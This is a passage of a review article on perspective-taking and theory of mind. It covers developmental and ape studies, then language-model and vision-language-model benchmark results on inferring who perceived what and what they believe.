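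The third story is the critical one because the access rules and belief reasoning predict the same answers in the better-known pair in the first two rows. Fabricius and colleagues used stories of this kind, along with other true-belief tasks, in three studies with 108 children and found a U-shaped pattern in performance. Three-year-olds tended to pass the true-belief tasks by naming the real state of things, four- and five-year-olds did worse, and older children did better again. The researchers judged that 29 per cent of children aged four and a half were reasoning about beliefs, compared with 64 per cent of those aged six and a half. In earlier studies using tasks like the one in the last row, many five- and six-year-olds who had passed the standard test chose the irrelevant third option.

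Fabricius's critics accept that the dip is real but explain it differently. They argue that asking where Sally will look seems pointless when everyone in the true-belief story has watched the object move, so a four-year-old may suspect a trick and search for a way Sally could be wrong. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested both explanations on 165 children aged four to seven. In their story, a cat watched a flower being moved. In some versions, she then left and came back, which should trigger the access rules. Some versions included a cow who had missed the move, which gives a reason to ask about the cat.

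The 117 children who passed an ordinary false-belief test gave the right answer only 20 per cent of the time when the cat left and there was no cow. That is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the children were following some line of reasoning. They did better than chance in every other version. In the most telling one, the cat left and there was a cow. A child with only the access rules should say that both animals will go to the wrong box, but children usually gave the right answer for each.

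Fabricius replied in 2026 that the oldest children produced this result. In his reanalysis, children aged seven and a half scored 90 per cent in that version, while those aged four and a half scored 55 per cent, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that he included children who had failed the ordinary false-belief test, and neither theory predicts that those children will do well. Among those who passed it, every age group scored at least 75 per cent. This is the right comparison, but it rests on few children. 117 children spread evenly over four ages and four versions would make about seven per group, and fewer of the youngest had passed. Rakoczy and Schidelko now accept that children may understand belief and still sometimes fall back on the access rules.

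*Authors' Response to Commentaries on W. V. Fabricius, et al. (2021)* (Fabricius, 2022) discusses an example that shows how hard the two kinds of reasoning are to tell apart in ordinary life. A girl watches her uncle put on a bear costume and chase her twin brother, who runs away crying. Adults assume she understands that her brother thinks a bear is chasing him, but she may reason only that he can't see it is their uncle, doesn't know, and so does the wrong thing. Fabricius predicts that a girl who reasons this way could explain her brother's fear after seeing him run, but would not have expected it.

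### Adults know what others see, but do not always use it

Adults find all these questions easy, so researchers measure their speed and errors. In the *dot-perspective task*, which Dana Samson and colleagues published in 2010, a participant sees a picture of a room with discs on the walls and a human figure facing one of them. The participant is given a number and has to say whether it matches how many discs the figure can see or, on other trials, how many the participant can see. When a disc was behind the figure, so that the two counts differed, people were slower and made more mistakes, even when judging only what they themselves could see. Samson and colleagues concluded that people quickly and unintentionally work out what someone else sees.

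The rival explanation is that the figure draws attention to one side of the room. In 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues replaced it with an arrow, which cannot see, and found a similar slowdown. Other researchers kept the figure but blocked its view, which should remove the slowdown if people are tracking what the figure sees. The slowdown disappeared in a 2016 study by Tiziano Furlanetto and colleagues when participants believed that the figure's goggles were opaque, but it persisted in a 2017 study by Jane Conway and colleagues that used devices to allow or block the figure's view. *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* also concluded that people do not take the figure's perspective spontaneously. As long as such results conflict, the slowdown is weak evidence that adults carry out the first step automatically.

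There is less dispute about Level 2. In the experiment with the 6 and the 9 described earlier, Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly found no sign that adults automatically worked out which digit the figure saw. Some psychologists explain such differences by proposing two systems. One is fast but limited to simple relations such as who can see what, while the other is slow but can handle beliefs and appearances. Westra, in *Spontaneous Mindreading*, argues that adults' perspective-taking at both levels is too flexible and too efficient to be divided this way.

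The *Director Task* shows that people can still make mistakes after the first step has succeeded. In Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr's 2003 version, two people sat on opposite sides of an upright grid of compartments. The participant hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag and put the bag in the grid. The other person, the director, did not know what was in it. When he said "move the tape", he could only mean the cassette tape that both could see. Yet 71 per cent of participants tried to move the bag at least once in four opportunities, and 46 per cent did so at least half the time.

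These participants had hidden the object themselves, so they almost certainly knew that the director had not seen it, but they failed to use that fact when they interpreted his words. The second step here is working out what someone means, which is slightly different from working out what he believes, but in both cases a person can have the relevant information and fail to use it. Success is harder to interpret because, as Paula Rubio-Fernández has argued, a participant can do well just by ignoring the hidden objects, without thinking about the director's mind. The same doubt applies when researchers give the task to vision-language models.

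### Do apes know what a rival sees?

Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2000 that chimpanzees seem to take account of what a rival can see. They let a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee into a room from opposite sides. One piece of food lay in the open and another behind a barrier, where only the low-ranking animal could see it. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the hidden piece more often than the one in the open.

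The ape may have reasoned that its rival could not see the food and so would not go for it, or it may only have followed a rule such as "avoid food that a rival has faced". Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that more experiments of the same kind could not distinguish between these explanations. To work out what a rival sees, an ape has to rely on something observable, such as the direction of the rival's head and the absence of a barrier. A rule can link those same observations directly to what the rival will do next. Both explanations then predict the same choice, and they differ only in whether the ape also infers what the rival sees.

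The same question arises with human infants, who follow other people's gaze from an early age. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) describe a long-running debate over whether infants understand that an adult sees something or merely respond to the adult's head movement.

In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment, now known as the *goggles test*, to check whether an animal works out what others can see or only follows rules learned from watching their behaviour. The animal first wears two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that look alike from outside except for the colour of their rims. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. It has never watched anybody act while wearing them, so it has no past behaviour on which to base a rule. If it still treats the person differently depending on which pair they wear, it must have used its own experience to work out what they can see.

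Results with apes are mixed. When Vonk and Povinelli tried a version with chimpanzees, they did not find that the chimpanzees preferred to beg from the person who could see. In 2015 Katja Karg and colleagues let chimpanzees try looking through two objects, only one of which was see-through. Both objects later looked equally opaque from where the chimpanzees sat. The chimpanzees did not use what they had learned about the objects when following a person's gaze, but they did when competing with a person for food.

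In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues extended the test to false belief. They tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Some had learned that a barrier was opaque, and others that they could see through it. The apes then watched a film in which an object moved while a man was behind such a barrier. Those that had learned it was opaque tended to look where he would wrongly expect the object to be, and the others did not. In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues had found much the same in 18-month-old infants, using blindfolds instead of barriers. Because both groups in each study watched the same actions, the results are difficult to explain by a rule learned from other people's behaviour.

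There is a possible explanation for them, however. Robert Lurz has argued that an ape could learn from its own experience that the opaque barrier blocks the line between eyes and object, and apply this to others without any idea of what it is like to see. That might be enough to predict where someone will look. *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* discusses an experiment that suggests a limit in infants. If infants learn only after the event that someone's sunglasses were opaque, they have to correct what they thought she had seen, and then the belief they had attributed to her. The 18-month-olds in the experiment failed to do this.

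*Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* used a similar method with older children. They had to choose between two informants, one of whom could see through a screen while someone hid a reward. At first, children could succeed by learning which visual cue went with a correct answer. The researchers then changed the situation so that the learned cue favoured one informant and reasoning about who could see favoured the other. Children shifted from relying on cues to reasoning about who could see between the ages of four and eight.

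### Does knowledge come before belief?

Phillips and colleagues argue that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. Children talk about knowing before they talk about thinking, and they pass tests of whether someone knows a fact before they pass tests of false belief. Adults judge what someone knows more quickly than what someone believes. Chimpanzees showed a similar pattern in a 2008 study by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues. They distinguished rivals who had seen where food was from rivals who had not, but they did not distinguish ignorant rivals from mistaken ones.

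The findings of Kano and Senju, however, suggest that infants and apes can attribute more than knowledge and ignorance, because otherwise they should not be able to predict mistaken searches. But this evidence comes from where the infants and apes looked, and Woo and colleagues cite several failures to replicate similar findings with toddlers.

Another objection comes from a set of tasks that Henry Wellman and David Liu gave to 75 preschoolers in 2004. In one task, the child says where she thinks a lost cat is, hears that a girl, Linda, thinks it is somewhere else, and has to say where Linda will look. Nobody tells the child where the cat really is. Children passed this task more often than one that asked whether someone who had not looked in a drawer knew what was in it. A later study of Chinese children found the reverse order. But in the cat task, the experimenter tells the child what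 Linda believes, so the child has to predict an action from a belief but does not have to work out the belief from anything Linda saw.

Fabricius's work raises a doubt about the other half of the claim. If four-year-olds think that Sally stops knowing where the marble is once she has left the room and come back, they are not yet attributing knowledge to her in the ordinary sense, because ordinary knowledge lasts after the seeing is over. They would connect seeing with knowing but lack the ability to keep track of what she knows after she stops seeing it, and predicting a belief requires that ability.

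## At which step do language models fail on written stories?

The language models of 2024 were mostly good at listing who had perceived what, but poor at answering questions about what those people then knew or believed. Jung and colleagues showed this in the first study to measure perception inference and perception-to-belief inference separately in language models. Newer models have since replaced all eight that they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3. The results still deserve a close look because most tests of newer models don't separate the two steps. Jung and colleagues also conclude that models struggle to ignore what a character missed, which follows less directly from the results than it seems to.

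### Two benchmarks and a list of perceivers

ToMi, which Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published in 2019, consists of short stories built from templates and modelled on the Sally-Anne test. In one, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar, where some boots are in a cupboard. Lucas leaves for the porch, Ella moves the boots to a pantry, and the question is where Lucas will look for them. Irrelevant sentences, such as "Ella likes the suit", interrupt the action. Templates can leave patterns that a model could exploit without following the story. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes a version of ToMi that is paraphrased to address this problem, and models do worse on it.

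FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses group conversations. In one, Gianna leaves, saying she has to change for a meeting, and Sara and Javier talk about training their pets before she comes back. FANToM has three kinds of question about what she missed. Belief questions ask what Gianna believes about it, answerability questions ask who knows the correct answer to a factual question about it, and information-access questions state the information and ask who has access to it. In the true-belief cases, the others bring the returning character up to date.

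Jung and colleagues labeled every sentence in both benchmarks with its correct perceivers. For *Percept-ToMi* they used 600 story-question pairs, 150 for each combination of first- or second-order and true or false belief. They drafted the labels with SymbolicToM, a program that tracks who witnesses each scene. After checking 50 stories, they found two recurring mistakes and corrected them throughout. In one, the program counted everyone in the room as perceiving a sentence like "Olivia loves the skirt", although Olivia had not told anyone.

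For *Percept-FANToM*, one of the researchers marked when each character joined and left the conversation, and the character counted as hearing everything in between. A character joins when they first speak and leaves at the last goodbye. Someone who arrives saying "you guys are having an interesting conversation" therefore counts as having heard none of it so far, although the remark suggests they heard some.

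The prompt that asks a model to list who perceived what each sentence describes also states the rule to apply. For ToMi, the rule is that characters perceive everything that happens where they are and nothing else. A high score therefore shows that a model can track who is where and apply a given rule, but not that it would apply the rule without being given it when the only question is where Lucas will look.

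Perception accuracy is the share of sentences for which the model names the right people. For belief, Jung and colleagues score ToMi by the share of questions answered correctly. For FANToM they use the strict score mentioned earlier, *set:ALL*, which requires correct answers to five types of question: a multiple-choice belief question, plus answerability and information access, each in a list version and a yes-or-no version. A model with an independent 80 per cent chance on each of five questions would score

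$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

or 33 per cent.

The mix of questions matters as much as the strictness. Four of the five types ask who knows or has access to something, and only one asks what a person believes. In the given-access condition, the model receives the correct list of perceivers, so it could answer the information-access questions almost by copying names. A wrong answer there means it failed to use the list, which is not quite the same as failing to infer a belief.

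### The correct list hardly helped

On average, the eight models named the right perceivers for 78.1 per cent of the sentences in Percept-ToMi and 92.6 per cent of the utterances in Percept-FANToM. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro lowered the Percept-ToMi average, and the other six models averaged about 88 per cent. The models did much worse on false beliefs. Their scores on ToMi's false-belief questions ranged from 12.7 per cent for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 90.4 per cent for GPT-4o, and none got above 2 per cent on the strict FANToM score for false-belief conversations.

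The models still got many false-belief questions wrong when they had the correct list of who perceived what, so failing to work out who perceived what does not fully explain their errors. Their average accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions was 50 per cent without the list and 52 per cent with it. On FANToM's false-belief conversations, the best strict score with the list was 4.5 per cent. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble getting from perception to belief.

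Individual models had large changes in accuracy that don't show up in the averages. The table gives ToMi accuracy, in per cent, for the five models that Jung and colleagues also tested on a third version of the text, which left out everything the character missed.

| Model | False belief: story only | False belief: with correct list | False belief: missed text deleted | True belief: story only | True belief: with correct list | True belief: missed text deleted |
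|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0 | 72.3 | 99.3 | 73.9 | 98.0 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 86.3 | 99.3 | 64.2 | 85.4 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7 | 38.4 | 98.7 | 89.4 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80.3 | 32.0 | 98.0 | 45.4 | 81.0 | 67.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7 | 60.7 | 97.0 | 74.3 | 89.4 | 75.7 |

The list had the oddest effect on Llama-3, whose accuracy fell from 80.3 to 32.0 per cent on false beliefs and rose from 45.4 to 81.0 per cent on true beliefs. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro shifted in the same direction by smaller amounts. Claude 3 Haiku shifted the other way, from 29.0 to 72.4 per cent on false beliefs and from 73.0 to 48.0 per cent on true ones. So in five of the eight models, the list improved accuracy on one kind of story and reduced it on the other. This looks more like a change in which container the model tends to name than like reasoning from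 the list.

Correct information shouldn't make a reasoner worse if the reasoner understands it, so the list's format may be part of the problem. The list is written in JSON, a data format, with each sentence inside brackets and quotation marks next to the names of its perceivers. Llama-3 may have followed the story less well in that form.

The list also leaves the model to infer who knows what others perceived. It gives only the perceivers of each sentence, and half of the ToMi questions are about second-order beliefs.

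Jung and colleagues also found no strong correlation between models' accuracy at perception inference and their accuracy on belief questions. On ToMi's true-belief stories, the correlation was close to zero. Accuracy with the list supplied correlated more strongly with ordinary belief accuracy, at above 0.6 on FANToM. They infer that the models' belief answers are not directly linked to their ability to work out who perceived what.

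Eight models are too few to establish that. With eight data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. On FANToM, six of the eight models had perception accuracies between 89 and 98 per cent, and all eight had false-belief scores close to zero, so there was little variation from which to measure a correlation.

The result for ToMi's true-belief stories has a simpler explanation, since a model can answer those questions just by saying where the object really is. GPT-3.5 Turbo named the right perceivers for only 22.8 per cent of the sentences but answered 79.2 per cent of the belief questions correctly.

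### Deleting what the character missed

The third version of the text raised accuracy much more. Jung and colleagues used the correct lists to delete everything the character had not perceived. Lucas's version of the story ends when he reaches the porch, and the boots never leave the cupboard. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions rose from 72.3 per cent with the list to 99.3 per cent after the deletion, and all five models reached at least 97 per cent.

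The results on FANToM's false-belief conversations were more mixed. GPT-4o rose from 0.6 to 57.1 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo from 2.8 to 33.6 per cent. Llama-3 reached 16.1 per cent and Claude 3 Sonnet 5.8 per cent, while Mixtral fell from 4.5 to 3.9 per cent.

These experiments use correct lists, which are not normally available. Jung and colleagues therefore propose *PercepToM*, a method that relies on the model's own judgements. The model lists the perceivers of each sentence, a simple program keeps only the sentences the character is listed as perceiving, and the model answers from those. Because the method depends on perception inference, they left out the three models that had done worst at it.

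Comparing PercepToM with the version that uses correct lists shows how much the models' perception errors lowered their scores. On ToMi's false-belief questions, Llama-3 scored 98.0 per cent with the correct lists and 74.4 per cent with its own. GPT-4o lost 8 points, Claude 3 Sonnet lost 5, Mixtral lost less than one, and GPT-4 Turbo lost none. On FANToM's false-belief questions, no model lost more than 3 points. Mistakes about who perceived what were therefore a serious problem for Llama-3 on ToMi and a fairly small one elsewhere.

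Average perception accuracy is a poor guide to these costs, because a belief can depend on a single sentence. Suppose that a model labels 92.6 per cent of utterances correctly and that its errors are independent. Its chance of labelling ten utterances without a mistake is

$$0.926^{10} \approx 0.46,$$

or 46 per cent. For a whole FANToM conversation, which has about 24 utterances, the chance is about 16 per cent.

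Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that overlooks someone's return will probably mislabel several utterances in a row, so the errors will be concentrated in fewer conversations. Many errors also don't change the answer. In an example from Jung and colleagues, the model leaves Ella out of the people who saw Lucas leave the cellar, which doesn't affect where Lucas will look for the boots.

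A single perception error can also lead to a wrong answer about belief while barely lowering the average perception score. In the 12-sentence story about the boots, a model that mislabelled only the sentence in which Ella moves them would score 92 per cent for perception and could still be wrong about what Lucas believes.

A model could make one decisive error in every false-belief story in ToMi and still be almost as accurate at perception inference there as in the true-belief stories. If stories have about 12 sentences each, the gap would be only about 8 percentage points. Jung and colleagues point out that six of the eight models were about as accurate in both kinds of story, with gaps of less than 10 points. Four of the six show no real drop, but accuracy in the false-belief stories is 7.6 points lower for Claude 3 Haiku and 9.6 points lower for Llama-3, roughly what one such error per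 story would produce. Llama-3 also lost the most when it had to rely on its own labels.

### Is the problem a failure to ignore?

Psychologists use the term *inhibitory control* for the ability to ignore something irrelevant while pursuing a goal. In children it is closely linked to theory of mind. Someone who knows that the boots are in the pantry has to hold that answer back to say that Lucas will look in the cupboard. Jung and colleagues suggest that language models are weak at inhibitory control. The models had the correct perceivers both with the list and after the deletion, but they did much better after the deletion, which removed the irrelevant text.

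The two conditions also differ in format. With the list, the model receives JSON. After the deletion, it receives plain text under a heading that identifies these as the scenes Lucas knows about. Llama-3's rise from 32.0 to 98.0 per cent therefore combines the effects of the deletion, the heading and the return to plain text. It scored 80.3 per cent on the complete story in plain text, so the deletion itself may have contributed closer to 18 points than 66. Format can't explain much of the gain for Claude 3 Sonnet, which scored only 27.7 per cent on the complete story.

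Deleting the text also spares the model one step of the reasoning, setting aside what the agent did not perceive. In the shortened story, the boots have only ever been in the cupboard, so a reader can answer correctly without thinking about Lucas's mind. A model might fail on the complete story because it doesn't suppress the later location, or because it doesn't treat Lucas's ignorance of the move as relevant. Deletion would help in both cases, so we can't infer from the improvement which one caused the failure.

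Jung and colleagues also tried keeping the whole story and adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. GPT-4o then answered 98.7 per cent of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly, and Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 27.7 to 88.0 per cent. This suggests that these models could disregard the later location when they worked through the story in steps. But Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on true beliefs fell from 89.4 to 61.0 per cent, so some of its improvement may have come from saying more often that the character is mistaken.

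The true-belief results are the hardest to explain as a failure to ignore what the character missed. Four of the five models were less accurate on ToMi's true-belief stories after the deletion than with the list. GPT-4o scored only 66.0 per cent, even though the texts contained only what the character knew and so had no misleading later location to ignore.

Jung and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question contributes to the errors. SymbolicToM also removes what the character missed, but it changes "Where will Bob look for the celery?" to "Where is the celery?". With SymbolicToM, all five models scored at least 99.7 per cent on true beliefs. They evidently could find the object in the text, but often erred when asked where a person would look for it. This resembles the suggestion that four-year-olds fail true-belief tasks because asking where someone will look seems to imply that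 she is wrong. Language models are trained on many stories whose point is that a character is wrong. This could be why GPT-4o failed, but that is a guess the study did not test.

*CogRSI* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test of whether unperceived text does harm. It used Qwen3.5, an open model, with its built-in thinking mode off. The model labelled the perceivers itself, then answered each question several times and took a vote. It read either the complete story with the perceivers' names added or a version with the text the character had missed deleted. Across a set of story benchmarks, accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher with the complete, labelled story, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 2.0. If the model had trouble ignoring unperceived text, keeping that text should have lowered accuracy.

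The result is not decisive, because those benchmarks also include questions about things like emotions and lies, and the deleted sentences may contain evidence for the answers. For questions about what a named person in a conversation believes, Zheng and colleagues' own system does remove what that person missed. Like Jung and colleagues, they also found that labels alone help little. On belief questions about stories, the model scored 76.9 per cent when it read only the plain text and 78.4 per cent with only the version that marked perceivers.

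Weak inhibition may well have contributed to the failures in 2024. Jung and colleagues showed more firmly that models could have correct information about who perceived what and still not use it. People in the Director Task made a similar mistake when they reached for an object they knew the director had not seen.

### What newer models still get wrong

The best models now do much better on FANToM than they did in 2023, but they still do worse than people. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, answered every question about a piece of information correctly in 12.3 per cent of cases. A 2026 re-run used 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets of questions, sampled to keep the original mix of conversation lengths and belief types. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in 67.4 per cent of these sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60 per cent. People score 87.5 per cent.

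With 174 sets, GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of about seven points, so its gap from the human score is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise since 2023 is harder to measure exactly, because the re-run used a language model to grade the answers instead of the original text-matching rules.

The newer models did best at choosing between two statements about what someone believes. They still did clearly worse than people at listing everyone who knew an answer or had access to a piece of information. This seems to reverse the 2024 result, because listing who has access to information is closer to perception inference than answering a belief question is. The format may account for part of the difference, since guessing between two options gives the right answer half the time, while a list is wrong if it omits one person.

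The models sometimes included people on these lists who had arrived too late to hear the information. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard about it. At other times, the models left out people who had been present, apparently because nobody in the conversation had explicitly confirmed that those people knew.

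A few of the failures come from flaws in the benchmark. In one conversation, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina does not know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, which is reasonable if Collin has mistaken her for Elena.

Models also struggle with latecomers on belief questions. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 324 of FANToM's belief questions. GPT-5.4 answered 88.0 per cent correctly with a step-by-step prompt and 93.2 per cent when it first filtered the conversation down to what the character had heard. Filtering raised the other three models' scores by 2.5 to 6.5 points. These gains are far smaller than GPT-4o's in 2024, but the scores aren't directly comparable, since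 Lei and colleagues counted each belief question separately and Jung and colleagues required five types of answer to be right.

With a more elaborate method, which rebuilds the viewpoint of each character named in the question, GPT-5.4 reached 97.5 per cent. Lei and colleagues report that the remaining errors come mainly from misreading the conversation. A model may treat a character who heard only the end of a discussion as having heard all of it. It may also link a later remark to an earlier one and treat everyone who heard the later remark as knowing about the earlier one. Both are mistakes in perception inference, and deleting unheard text can't correct them, because the model must first identify what the character did not hear.

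Newer models show much less progress when they have to answer without working through the conversation. Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 on a strict version of FANToM with thinking switched off. It scored 8.0 per cent when it answered directly, 18.0 per cent with a vote over nine answers, and 28.0 per cent with their complete system. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) had models return only the label of an option. With two options per question, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 72.2 per cent on FANToM and 70.9 per cent on a set of ToMi questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 77.6 and 72.4 per cent on the same questions.

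These results are too limited to show that nothing has improved in three years. GPT-5.6 Luna is only one recent model, and the ToMi comparison uses 254 questions, too few to make a 1.5-point difference meaningful. How a test collects answers evidently matters as much as the model's age. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show whether those models still lose track of who heard what.

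A model can also answer every question about a story correctly while being wrong about what the characters know. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models write out the beliefs of everyone in a story, and compared these with the models' answers to ordinary questions about it. In some cases, a model got all the questions right but described a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was away. In their illustrative example, Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob has left. The model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but also writes that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Since Bob missed the move, he should think that she still believes it is in the box.

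Bawatneh and colleagues also had ten models label a set of beliefs, including for truth and for access (whether the information was private, shared by some characters or public). The models matched the reference labels 56 to 75 per cent of the time for access and 66 to 87 per cent for truth. The access scores need some caution because GPT-5 got 67 per cent and the much smaller Mistral Small 75 per cent, which suggests that the score partly reflects how a model distinguishes "shared" from "public". The reference labels also came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose labels the researchers had first compared with human labels for 21 stories. Cases in which a model attributes knowledge to an absent character are clearer evidence, though Bawatneh and colleagues do not say how common they are.

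### Tracking who was there is easier than working out what they saw

The median accuracy of about 20 per cent on perception in CogToM seems to contradict the 2024 results. Tong and colleagues found that scores on belief varied widely, with the leading models doing much better than the middling ones.

The contradiction largely disappears because the tests measure different kinds of perception. In ToMi and FANToM, a character perceives an event by being present when it happens. CogToM's two perception tasks are about viewpoint. In one, an object shows different pictures to people in different positions. In the other, the model reads how some objects look from one position and has to work out how they look to someone standing elsewhere. A model that can track who is in the cellar may still be unable to work out how the cellar looks from the far end.

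The second of these tasks is also less varied than its 300 questions suggest. GPT-5.1 wrote new questions for most of CogToM's tasks, but it couldn't produce usable ones for this task. Tong and colleagues instead made all 300 by having a script swap the names of the objects in five existing examples. A model that can't handle one arrangement of objects will therefore fail many of the questions for the same reason. The low scores show that models have trouble with these arrangements, but not how they would do on a wider range.

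CogToM's See-Know Task comes closest to testing the link between perceiving and knowing. In this task, a character's knowledge and behaviour depend on what the character has perceived. GPT-5.1 scored 62 per cent on it, compared with 96 per cent on a task about hidden emotions, which children usually master later. The models in CogToM had to answer with only a letter, without any explanation or reasoning. GPT-5.1 might do better on the See-Know Task if it could work step by step, since doing so considerably improved the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet on false beliefs.

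## Can vision-language models work out what another agent sees?

Vision-language models can only partly work out what another agent sees. They can often tell whether an object is in front of a person in a picture, but they are poor at following the person's gaze and unreliable at judging how things look from where that person stands. Many also correctly identify what someone can see but then act as if that person could see everything, a mistake also found with written stories.

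A story gives away much of what a picture leaves open. "Lucas leaves for the porch" settles that Lucas can't see into the cellar. To learn the same thing from an image, a model may have to do four things:

1. Find the agent.
2. Read which way the agent's head, body and eyes are pointing.
3. Check the line of sight, that is, whether the object lies in the agent's field of view with nothing in the way.
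4. Transform the view, working out how the object looks from the agent's position.

The first three are enough for Level 1 perspective-taking, but Level 2 also needs the fourth. Most tests involve several of these at once, so the possible causes of a low score on "what does she see?" need to be separated, much as they do for a low score on "what does she believe?".

### Finding the person and following her eyes

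Test designers usually make the agent easy to find, by showing only one person or saying where she is. *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes some harder cases in its benchmark of about 8,000 questions on where people are looking. The description in these cases fits more than one person or thing, and the right response is to decline to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol declined about 5 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 62 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score may partly reflect a habit of answering whatever a user asks. But a model that picks one of two women without noticing the ambiguity may then work out the wrong woman's view.

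When it was clear who the question was about, GPT-5.6 Sol identified what the person was looking at 51 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 61 per cent. On a choice of four gaze directions, where guessing gives 25 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 79 per cent. Both models are from 2026, but stronger ones were available by the end of the year.

The pictures evidently contain enough information for models to do better. Tang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on some 303,000 questions about gaze. Its score rose from 39 to 76 per cent on targets and from 24 to 86 per cent on directions. It helped that the test images came from the same collections as the training images, but the large general models' weakness is clearly not due to a lack of size.

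*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between general models and specialised gaze models in marking the exact point someone was looking at. The gap was much smaller for social questions, such as whether two people are looking at each other. Perhaps the general models can answer some of these from the situation, since people in conversation usually look at each other.

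Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, looked for the cause of such errors. They photographed a man sitting at a table and looking at one of two, three or four objects, and asked models which one. The table gives accuracy for photographs in which he held his head however he liked. The human participants saw an earlier set of photographs of about the same difficulty.

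| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, was barely better than GPT-4o, from 2024. In other photographs, the man kept his head still and moved only his eyes. When there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 chose the one his head was pointing at more often than the one he was looking at. The direction of his eyes had no statistically detectable effect on its answers. It did affect GPT-4o's answers, but less than the direction of his head did.

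Blurry eyes do not fully explain the models' errors. People could do the task with images of the same low resolution, and sharper images did not help GPT-5.2. The models also did worse than people when head and eyes pointed the same way, so they were misreading the head as well. Zhang, Feng and colleagues think the most likely cause is training data with few clear pictures of eyes, and especially few in which eyes and head point in different directions. In support, they found that training a specialised gaze model on a small set of their photographs raised its accuracy on the conflicting ones from 16 to 34 per cent, which is still low. The study is limited in that its main set of photographs shows only one man and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

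The direction of Sally's head usually shows whether she *could* see the basket, but not always whether she *noticed* the marble leaving it. If she keeps her face towards Anne but glances down at the basket at that moment, a model that relies on head direction will infer that she missed the move.

### Is the object in view?

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, tested the remaining parts more separately. Their *Rotating Figure Task* shows a room from above, with a person in the middle who can face in any direction and a digit or letter on the floor nearby. The researchers tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and o3 and o4-mini from 2025, which reason before they answer. Each model answered 27,000 questions.

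Some of those questions were controls. The models named the symbol on the floor correctly 82 to 91 per cent of the time. They did worse at saying which way the person was facing. In trial runs they struggled so much with this that Prunty and colleagues added an arrow to the pictures, pointing along the person's line of sight. Even with the arrow, o3 named the colour of the wall in front of the person only 72 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 59 per cent. Some of these failures are excusable because the person was facing a corner. Without those pictures, o3 scored 80 per cent and GPT-4o 66 per cent.

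The arrow makes the task easier to interpret but narrower. Passing shows that a model can use a marked direction, but not that it can infer one from a person's body. Nothing in the room blocks the person's view, so the Level 1 question of whether the person can see the symbol only tests whether the model can tell if the symbol is in front of the person or behind them.

On that question, where guessing would score 50 per cent, o4-mini was right 98 or 99 per cent of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, and a little over 80 per cent when the person faced more to one side. o3 scored between 75 and 79 per cent at every angle, partly because some of its answers were not among the options. GPT-4o scored between 67 and 78 per cent.

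Earlier work had found Level 1 weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues report that Gracjan Góral and colleagues adapted the dot-perspective task for GPT-4o and older models and found the models impaired, especially on questions about where things were relative to the figure. According to Zhou and Kong, 3D-PC, a 2024 benchmark by Drew Linsley and colleagues, showed that neural networks that could judge depth and the order of objects still failed badly at both levels of perspective-taking.

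### How it looks from there

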